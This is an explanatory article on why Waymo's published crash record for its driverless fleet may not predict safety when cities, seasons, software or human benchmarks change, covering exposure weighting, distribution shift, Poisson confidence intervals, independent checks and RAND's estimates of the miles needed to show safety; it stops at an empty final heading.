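# Why a Good Safety Record May Not Predict the Safety of a Self-Driving System When Conditions Change

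## What does a crash record measure, and when does it predict the future?

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human driver responsible. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, carries passengers in cars driven by an ADS in several US cities and publishes both its crashes and its mileage. Calculating a crash rate requires both. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, reports that by December 2025 no other developer had released enough data for a rigorous analysis. The relevant mileage is rider-only miles, which a car covers with no human driver behind the wheel. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million of these miles by the end of June 2026, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had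 over the same distance.

An ADS may have crashed less often than human drivers over a long period, but its crash rate is an average over the streets, hours, weather, traffic and software of that period. When the fleet enters a new city, winter comes, or engineers install a new release, that average no longer describes the current mix of driving. The ADS may then lose its advantage over human drivers, keep it, or increase it. We cannot tell which from the old rate without some further reason to think that the new driving resembles the old in the ways that matter for crashes.

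### The system's rate and the human rate

A company approves its system for an operational design domain, which is a set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reports that in mid-2024 Waymo's domain included nearly all non-freeway roads with speed limits up to 50 mph, and excluded heavy fog, heavy rain and blowing sand above set thresholds. The crash rate depends on how often each condition comes up, as well as on which conditions are permitted. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) therefore treats an operating domain as a probability distribution over scenarios.

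Crash rate here means the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a given severity per million miles. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. An analyst who counted crashes for humans but crashed vehicles for the self-driving fleet would make the fleet look twice as dangerous, relative to humans, as it is.

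Now divide all driving into situations, such as "downtown street, Friday night, dry" or "suburban road, morning, rain". Write p(s) for the share of the fleet's miles in situation s (its exposure), and f(s) for the system's crash rate there. The overall crash rate is

R = Σ p(s) f(s)

with the sum running over all situations. Software engineers have long used the same idea. They call the weights an operational profile, a term that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) traces to Musa in 1993, and they compute a program's failure probability by weighting each input by the chance that it comes next.

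The human benchmark uses the same weights with human crash rates h(s):

H = Σ p(s) h(s)

H is the rate that local human drivers would have had if they had driven where and when the fleet did. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark this way, and their San Francisco data show how much the weights matter. The human figures in the table are from 2016 and cover police-reported crashes.

| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Human crash rate (average = 1) |
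|---|---|---|---|
| 3 AM to 6 AM | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 AM to 9 AM | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 AM to 3:30 PM | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 PM to 6:30 PM | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 PM to 3 AM | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

The human rates, weighted by the human shares, add up to 1.00, as they should. Using Waymo's shares instead raises the total to about 1.08 on these rounded figures (Chen and colleagues report 1.07), although nobody's driving has changed. The adjustment for place is larger. San Francisco's human rate rises from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles when the weights follow Waymo's routes, which run more through busy commercial areas. In a later Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues matched place, hour and day together across four counties and got a benchmark 1.41 to 1.71 times the unadjusted one, depending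 on crash severity.

What people usually quote is the ratio of the two rates, and a little algebra shows when that ratio is robust:

R / H = Σ w(s) × f(s) / h(s), where w(s) = p(s) h(s) / H

The weight w(s) is the share of human crashes that would fall in situation s on the fleet's mix of miles. If the system had one fifth of the human crash rate in every situation, the ratio would be one fifth on any mix of miles. But the system's advantage seems to be uneven, since Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from about 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. If the fleet drives more of its miles where the advantage is smaller, its overall advantage shrinks, and if f(s) exceeds h(s) in enough of those situations, the fleet can end up with a higher crash rate than human drivers.

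### Four ways the comparison can move

**Exposure, p.** When the clocks go back in November, the drive home falls after dark. The car and the road are the same, but more of the miles are driven in the dark. Waymo's expansion in San Francisco similarly changed the mix of its miles. Its first 100,000 rider-only miles there were mostly in the Sunset neighborhood, where human crash rates are below the city's average, and the service then spread to the dense northeast. Over that expansion, the human benchmark for Waymo's routes rose from below the county rate to more than 30% above it, according to Scanlon and colleagues. A fleet whose crash rate stayed flat through those months would have been improving relative to human drivers, but a raw crash count would not have shown the improvement.

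**The system's behaviour, f.** If a software update makes the car brake earlier for yellow lights, it may have fewer collisions in intersections but be rear-ended more often, even on the same street at the same hour. The crash rate can also change without an update, for instance if other drivers learn that a robotaxi always yields and start to cut in front of it. Waymo's record pools all its software releases, with more weight on recent ones because the fleet has grown. The f(s) in the record is therefore an average over versions and may differ from the rate of the version now on the road.

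**Some situations are absent from the record.** If a car that has only driven in Phoenix meets packed snow, its record provides no estimate of f(snow), because p(snow) was zero in the old sum. Waymo acknowledges that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall and that neither its data nor the human benchmark includes it. Freeways are a similar case. Waymo leaves them out of its published comparison because it has few miles there, and Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues had to construct separate human benchmarks for them in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. Many rare situations are harder to list in advance than snow or freeways.

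**Human performance, h.** If most families on a street replace their old cars with ones that brake automatically for pedestrians, human drivers there crash less, and a robotaxi's safety advantage shrinks even though it drives exactly as before. Scanlon and colleagues report that deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States fell from 3.35 in 1976 to 1.20 in 2024. Benchmarks lag behind such trends. In their main analysis, Chen and colleagues weighted human crash data from 2022 by Waymo miles that ran to June 2024. The error from a two-year lag is probably small compared with the differences between places. On surface streets, human drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston, according to Autonomous Vehicle International's report on Waymo's research.

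A move to a new city can bring all four at once. For the system's own rate, if primes mark the new values, the total change splits into two parts:

R′ − R = Σ [p′(s) − p(s)] f(s) + Σ p′(s) [f′(s) − f(s)]

The left-hand sum is the effect of the change in exposure at the old crash rates, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the change in crash rates at the new exposure. An analyst can calculate the exposure part from old data and a forecast of where the fleet will drive, if the old data are good enough to estimate f(s) for each situation. Estimating the crash-rate part requires evidence about the new system or the new conditions. The split can't be calculated for a situation with no past miles, because f(s) has no value there.

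The split also depends on how finely we divide the situations. If "night" is a single category and a larger share of nights are wet than before, f(night) goes up although neither the software nor the wet road has changed. A shift in exposure within the category then looks like worse driving. Chen and colleagues warn of this problem in their own benchmark, whose map cells average about 1.27 square kilometers and whose public traffic data lack many local roads.

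### The same changes in machine learning

Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift when the data a model receives differs from the data on which it was trained or measured. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. Under concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. For example, if a city bans right turns on red, the light and the junction look the same as before, but the correct action is different.

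If x stands for the driving situation and y for whether a crash follows, a change in exposure is covariate shift, and a change in f(s) corresponds to concept shift. The match is loose because machine-learning researchers normally hold the model fixed and let the world vary, whereas a software update replaces the model. Encountering a situation absent from the record is an extreme covariate shift, since the new inputs lie outside the old data. The standard definitions don't cover improvement in human drivers because they don't compare the model with humans.

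Distinguishing the causes of a drop in performance is useful because the remedies differ. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) examined a model that predicts whether people have jobs. Trained on census data from West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. They divide such a drop into parts due to more cases that are hard but familiar, a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment, and kinds of people who were rare or missing in the training data. Reweighting the old data can help with the familiar hard cases. A changed relationship, known as concept shift, may require new labeled data from Maryland or better input variables, and the missing groups require data about those groups. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no method can be robust to arbitrary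 concept shift without later learning about the change. Similarly, a long crash record can be reweighted for a new mix of conditions in which the system has already driven, but new data is needed for conditions it hasn't driven in or where the crash rates themselves have changed.

### What the confidence interval covers

Crash counts are partly luck, so published rates come with error bars. The usual model is the Poisson distribution. If a fleet with a true rate of λ crashes per million miles drives m million miles, the probability of exactly k crashes is

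P(k) = e^(−λm) (λm)^k / k!

The average count is λm and the typical scatter is the square root of λm, so a fleet that would average 100 crashes will often have 90 or 110. The model assumes a constant rate and independent events. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make nearly the same assumptions, that each mile has the same small probability of a crash, whatever happened in any other mile. They add that this may not really hold but is often an acceptable approximation.

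A Poisson distribution can describe the number of crashes over past miles even if the crash rate varies between situations, such as quiet and busy streets. If the counts in the separate situations are independent and each follows a Poisson distribution, their total does too, with an average of m × R. The assumption of independence matters more than the assumption of a constant rate. A common-cause failure, in which one cause makes many vehicles fail at the same time, produces crashes in clusters. If every fault led to two crashes, the count would have twice the variance of a Poisson count with the same average, and the correct interval would be about 1.4 times as wide.

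In an example from Waymo's methodology pages, its vehicles had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 1.65. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.67. If the same fleet drove the same mix of miles many times, and an interval were computed each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The human rate is far above 0.67, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

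That interval reflects only sampling error, the scatter that would remain if nothing about the driving changed. Applying it to next year's miles requires assuming that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time. Zhao and colleagues limit constant-rate models to an "unchanging vehicle that operates under statistically unchanging conditions". The Poisson formula has no term for a new city or a new software release, and more data of the same kind would not add one. With 3,400 crashes at the same rate instead of 34, the interval would narrow to about 3% either side of the estimate. If a change in conditions then raised the true rate by half, the new rate would lie far outside that interval.

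Some statistical models let the rate vary. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point to one of them, the non-homogeneous Poisson process, for events such as human drivers taking over from the system during tests. Such a model can follow a trend in past data, but forecasting with it still requires assuming that the trend will continue.

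## What do the published records of driverless cars show?

Waymo has by far the largest public record that pairs driverless crashes with driverless miles. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million rider-only miles, against 3.77 for its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. Over 271.3 million miles, that is 841 fewer injury crashes than expected at the benchmark rate. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle are also down 82%, from 1.61 to 0.29 per million miles, and crashes with a serious injury or death are down 95%, from 0.21 to 0.01. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

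| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Reduction | Airbag crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% | 0.30 / 1.32 | 77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% | 0.32 / 1.93 | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% | 0.28 / 1.23 | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% | 0.24 / 2.32 | 90% |
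| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% | 0.23 / 2.77 | 92% |

Waymo's injury rate varies by less than a factor of two between cities, while the benchmark rate for human drivers varies by more than a factor of three. San Francisco has the highest benchmark and accounts for about 30% of the miles but, based on these rounded rates, nearly 60% of the injury crashes avoided. An error in its benchmark would change the overall result more than an error in any other city's.

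The serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. A reduction of 55 crashes, or 95%, implies about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. The exact Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so sampling error alone could put the reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it has the report. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, saying it has too few miles.

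The advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for humans, over 7.14 million miles to October 2023. At about 170 million miles, Waymo put the reduction in injury crashes at 82%, the same as now, so the reduction over the 100 million miles since then must have been about the same. The oldest figures are not strictly comparable with the newest because in October 2024, according to its release notes, Waymo (2025) began to count injuries of unknown severity and to reweight the benchmark by location. A cumulative rate also responds slowly to change. If the fleet had twice its usual injury rate over its next 10 million miles, the cumulative rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

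### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports filed under the Standing General Order. Through this order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved, inside or outside its car, reports an injury. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too.

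To calculate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo takes passenger-vehicle crashes from state databases of police reports, counts those on the types of road its cars use, and divides by local mileage on those roads. It then applies the location weighting described earlier.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo corrects its human injury benchmark for this by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes, because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported, so the human rates for those outcomes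 are probably too low. The airbag comparison is a useful check because it shows an 82% reduction without any correction.

Waymo's website no longer compares how often its cars and human drivers have minor collisions, though the company had good reasons for dropping these comparisons. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from the website, on the grounds that police reports in California miss many crashes that only damage property, but it kept the figures in its downloads. It stopped comparing property-damage crashes after NHTSA changed the reporting rules that month, because no data on human drivers follow the new rules. An operator must now report a crash with no injury and less than $1,000 of damage if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved, but generally not if another car bumped into it.

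### Where the advantage is large and where it is small

Waymo also divides injury crashes by type. In the table, "expected" is the number of crashes the human benchmark predicts over the same distance. A lateral crash is typically a sideswipe, and a secondary crash follows from an earlier collision.

| Crash type | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
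| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Lateral | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes are about a sixth of the injury crashes in the benchmark but nearly half of Waymo's. The pattern is similar for airbag crashes. Waymo had 12 at intersections, compared with 241 expected from the benchmark, and 34 front-to-rear, compared with 57 expected. It also had fewer head-on airbag crashes than expected (9 against 13) and fewer secondary ones (19 against 30), but neither of these last two differences is statistically significant.

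*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the Waymo team's earlier, peer-reviewed version of this breakdown, covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes there (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles were also significantly less frequent, as were single-vehicle and secondary crashes, but front-to-rear crashes were not. No crash type was significantly more frequent. In the newer breakdown, which covers nearly five times as many miles, the reduction at intersections is still 96%, and the front-to-rear reduction is now statistically significant.

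### Independent checks

Waymo publishes the report numbers for its crashes, so anyone can check its crash counts against the federal reports, but the mileage comes from Waymo alone. The fullest outside analysis is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers. It uses Waymo's mileage but its own crash counts and human baseline.

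Waymo adds unreported crashes to the count for human drivers, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the count for driverless cars. They read the reports of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and excluded those that were not on a public road, did not involve the automation or were not crashes. They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its doors. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

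Those 64 crashes in about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The human rate gives the most weight to the cities where people drive most. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead lowers the human rate to about 3.84 and makes Waymo's rate 67% lower, so the choice of weighting makes little difference here.

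In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate only 35% below the human rate, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the difference is that the 35% figure isn't limited to injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' rates were 0.31 for driverless cars and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%. But the human injury crash rate in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is 6.71, more than five times the human rate Teoh and colleagues used.

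Most of that gap seems to come from how each team defined the human baseline. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, where human drivers had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles. Chen and colleagues' benchmark was 5.86 for San Francisco alone and 8.08 on Waymo's routes. The correction for unreported injuries adds 47%. If the same ratios hold for injury crashes, these choices raise the human rate about fivefold. Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets its cars drove on, so 35% probably understates its advantage in the city. But the 90% estimate depends on two large adjustments, both uncertain.

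The city results in the IIHS data are uncertain because they are based on few crashes. Waymo had 25 crashes in San Francisco, which puts its rate between about 1.0 and 2.3 per million miles. The top of that range is just under the human rate of 2.40. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate, but it had only two crashes in about half a million miles, far too few to tell whether its cars did better or worse than human drivers.

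The IIHS data also help explain the front-to-rear figures. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the uncertainty interval for that figure includes no difference. An automated car can keep its distance from the car in front, but it has less control over the driver behind.

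Two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Nobody has published Waymo's mileage by road surface, so those 2 crashes can't be turned into a crash rate for wet roads. The low count could mean that the cars drive well on wet roads or that they rarely drive on them.

Of the 64 cars, 31 had nobody inside. A human-driven car always has at least one person who might get hurt, so injury comparisons favor a fleet that often drives empty. Among crashes involving empty Waymos, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and its airbag crashes are down by about as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes, although they may explain some of it.

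Insurance claims avoid the problem with police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over about 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo reports 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars with better safety features would have closed little of the gap. Liability claims mostly come from crashes in which somebody holds Waymo responsible, so they capture fewer of the crashes caused by other drivers' mistakes. Because Waymo took part, the study provides a second method of measurement but not a fully independent check.

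### What other operators publish

US rules require operators to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, which makes it impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash. Zoox and Tesla still say their technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

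Few driverless miles are on record for Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used about three quarters of a million driverless miles that Cruise reported to a California regulator. It gives rates between 14.1 and 63.9 crashes per million miles for seven groups of human and automated driving in San Francisco. These rates are many times those in the IIHS study, probably because they include very minor contacts. A difference between one operator's rate in one study and another operator's rate in the other would therefore mostly reflect different definitions of a crash.

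In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the share of driverless crashes of each type with the share in a national sample of police-recorded crashes by human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so Jang could include every operator. A large language model sorted the operators' written reports into the federal crash categories. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share in which one vehicle turned across the path of another was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on how Jang defined a crash serious enough to count. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

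Shares don't measure whether an operator crashes more or less often than people do. If a fleet had twice the human rate of every type of crash, its shares would match the human ones. The result also mostly reflects Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless incidents. The single-vehicle finding is more reliable than the one about turning crashes, because Jang could check the single-vehicle category against coded fields in the reports, and the model's errors made the difference look smaller than it was. No such check exists for turning crashes. The model's output also tended to follow the operators' own accounts. Of 26 crashes where the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only 7 that way.

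Jang's work also shows why the operators' reports are hard to compare with each other and with police data:

- Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from everybody else.
- Operators often tow a car because it can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes look 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, they disappear from the driverless data.
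- About 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes goes away when the comparison includes only automated cars with passengers.

### What the comparison leaves out

The benchmark covers only surface streets, but Waymo doesn't state whether its 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. The reported reductions can be reproduced only by using all of those miles as the denominator, so any freeway miles among them would be compared with a benchmark for surface streets. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile, so this would make the reductions look larger than they are. The effect is probably small, since Waymo launched its freeway service only in 2025.

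Waymo says the comparison covers five metropolitan areas, though the company now serves more than ten. New cities enter the comparison only after the fleet has built up miles in them. In mid-2025, for example, Waymo left Atlanta out because it had driven too little there, and added it later. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo also makes no adjustment for time of day, because its human mileage data are annual averages. Its San Francisco cars did relatively more of their driving at night, when the risk is higher, so the lack of adjustment probably understates Waymo's advantage there.

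These rates leave out bad driving that doesn't lead to a collision, such as blocking an ambulance or making an illegal turn. California barred Waymo from freeways after incidents that, Waymo says, involved no collisions or injuries. If a Waymo brakes and two other cars collide while avoiding it, that crash isn't counted unless something touches the Waymo. The rates also describe cars that can get help from remote staff in unusual situations, so they measure the whole service, not just the software.

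Even so, these problems are too small to overturn the main result. The benchmark would have to overstate the human rate of injury crashes by a factor of 5.6 to account for Waymo's entire overall advantage. In Los Angeles, where the advantage is smallest, the factor is 2.9. Even there, the human rate would be about twice Waymo's without any correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars therefore very likely had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets of these five areas up to June 2026. The size of the difference is less certain, particularly in San Francisco, and no other operator has published enough data to support a similar claim.

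## How many miles would be enough if nothing changed?

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to publish a rate for fatal crashes. The number of miles needed depends on how rare deaths are and how large a difference we want to detect. The simplest calculations assume the best case, in which the cars, their software and their surroundings never change and crashes follow the constant-rate model behind the Poisson formula.

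### Miles without a death

Let r be the probability of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which for a very small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). Suppose n is large enough to bring that chance down to 5%. A fleet with death rate r would then fail the test of driving n miles without a death 95% of the time, so a fleet that passes probably has a lower rate. For any confidence level C, setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives

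n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r per mile, a fleet must drive about 3/r miles without a failure. This is called the "rule of three" because −ln(0.05) is 2.996, or about 3. After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND Corporation, applies this formula to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance rises to about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to about 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components.

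A fleet with death rate r would fail the test 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that a fleet that passes has a 95% chance of being safer than human drivers. That chance also depends on how likely the fleet was to be safer before the test. A fleet can also fail despite being safer than human drivers. One with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would still fail about a quarter of the time.

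### Measuring a rate, or a modest improvement

Any large fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a death rate to within 20%. If a fleet has x deaths, the typical scatter in that count is √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x of the estimate. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate.

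Showing that a fleet is somewhat safer than human drivers takes even more. If H is the human rate and A is the fleet's true improvement (0.2 for 20%), the required distance is

n = (1 − A) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (A² × H)

The 1.645 gives a fleet that is no safer than human drivers at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives a safer fleet an 80% chance. Detecting a 20% improvement in deaths takes 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion, because halving A roughly quadruples the distance.

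| What the miles would show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is at most the human rate, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is below the human rate, if the fleet is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

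Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for the 20% improvement in deaths. That figure leaves out the 0.842, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only an even chance of passing. They kept all these totals in the journal edition, *Driving to safety* (2016). They also added a warning that developers would probably change the cars during a multi-year test, which could require more miles.

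### Why a large advantage in injuries shows up early

Reported injuries are about 71 times as common as deaths, so detecting the same percentage improvement takes about one seventy-first of the miles. Larger improvements also take fewer miles to detect. The formula above uses an approximation that needs about 30 failures, so an exact Poisson calculation is better for large improvements. If a fleet's death and injury rates were 80% below those of human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show the advantage in deaths, and about 8 million to show it in injuries.

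RAND's 2016 news release, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety*, said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. Waymo needed fewer miles than that to show a difference in injury crashes. By October 2023, after 7.14 million rider-only miles, its cars had had about 3 injury crashes, compared with 20 expected from the human benchmark. If the true rate had equaled the benchmark, the chance of so few crashes would have been about 3 in a million. But 10 million miles is still too few to draw conclusions about deaths or to detect small improvements.

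### What Waymo's miles show about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are about 1% short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. They doubted that a company could drive that far before releasing its cars, and Waymo accumulated its miles only after its cars were driving themselves on public streets.

The zero-failure formula applies to this mileage only if no Waymo car was in a fatal crash, including crashes that were another driver's fault, because the human death rate includes those too. Any fatal crashes should be among Waymo's roughly 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, a number that may still rise. The table shows what each possible number of fatal crashes would mean, counting each crash as one death.

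| Fatal crashes | Upper limit on the rate after 271.3 million miles (per 100 million, 95% confidence) | Miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Even with no fatal crashes, the mileage alone would fall just short of showing a death rate below the national one for 2013. With one fatal crash, it would fall far short. A count this small can't settle whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, who would have had about 3 deaths over the same distance, but it doesn't suggest that the cars are as deadly.

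The choice of human rate also matters when the result is this close. The US rate rose from 2013 to 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, and at the 2024 rate 250 million miles without a death would be enough. Kalra and Paddock's rate includes motorcyclists, who die at about 23 per 100 million miles, so leaving them out would lower the human rate and increase the miles needed. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, points out that the rate should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. At the 2015 rate of 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 291 million miles without one would be enough. All these rates are national and cover every kind of road, whereas Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

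### Can injuries stand in for deaths?

Driverless Future considers the focus on deaths the largest flaw in the RAND argument. It argues that a car much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably also better at avoiding fatal ones, so we can learn about its safety much earlier from ordinary crashes, which are more frequent.

Waymo's figures give this argument some support. Its injury-crash rate is 18% of the human benchmark, so its death rate could match the human one only if its injury crashes were about 5.6 times as likely to be fatal. If anything, they seem to be milder. About 3 of roughly 180 (less than 2%) involved a serious injury or death, compared with nearly 6% in the benchmark.

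The injury record is good evidence about deaths that arise from the same kinds of mistakes as injuries, but poor evidence about deaths with a separate cause, such as a rare fault that usually kills. Suppose a software error caused one fatal crash every 50 million miles. That error alone would produce 2 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But it would raise Waymo's injury-crash rate only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, which is well within the current rate's sampling error of about 0.57 to 0.77. The fault probably wouldn't show up in the injury record, and only the small count of deaths and serious injuries could reveal it.

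### The older result from software testing

Software engineers had faced this problem decades earlier with aircraft. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years if a single copy ran continuously.

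In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) worked through a stricter case, in which a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure would provide little evidence about the rate.

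Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini described tests of a command and control system in which engineers repaired the software after each failure. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing each of them improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from another debugging experiment to estimate how long one program would take to become reliable enough for an aircraft. Even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal use, finding the last of 17 bugs alone would take about 42 years.

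Matching human drivers is a much easier target. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one every 3.7 million hours. This rate is roughly 270 times the limit for aircraft, so a large fleet of cars can approach the required mileage within a few years. But if a developer claims that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, the cars would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a failure to support the claim, which is again impractical by testing alone.

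### Objections to the RAND calculation

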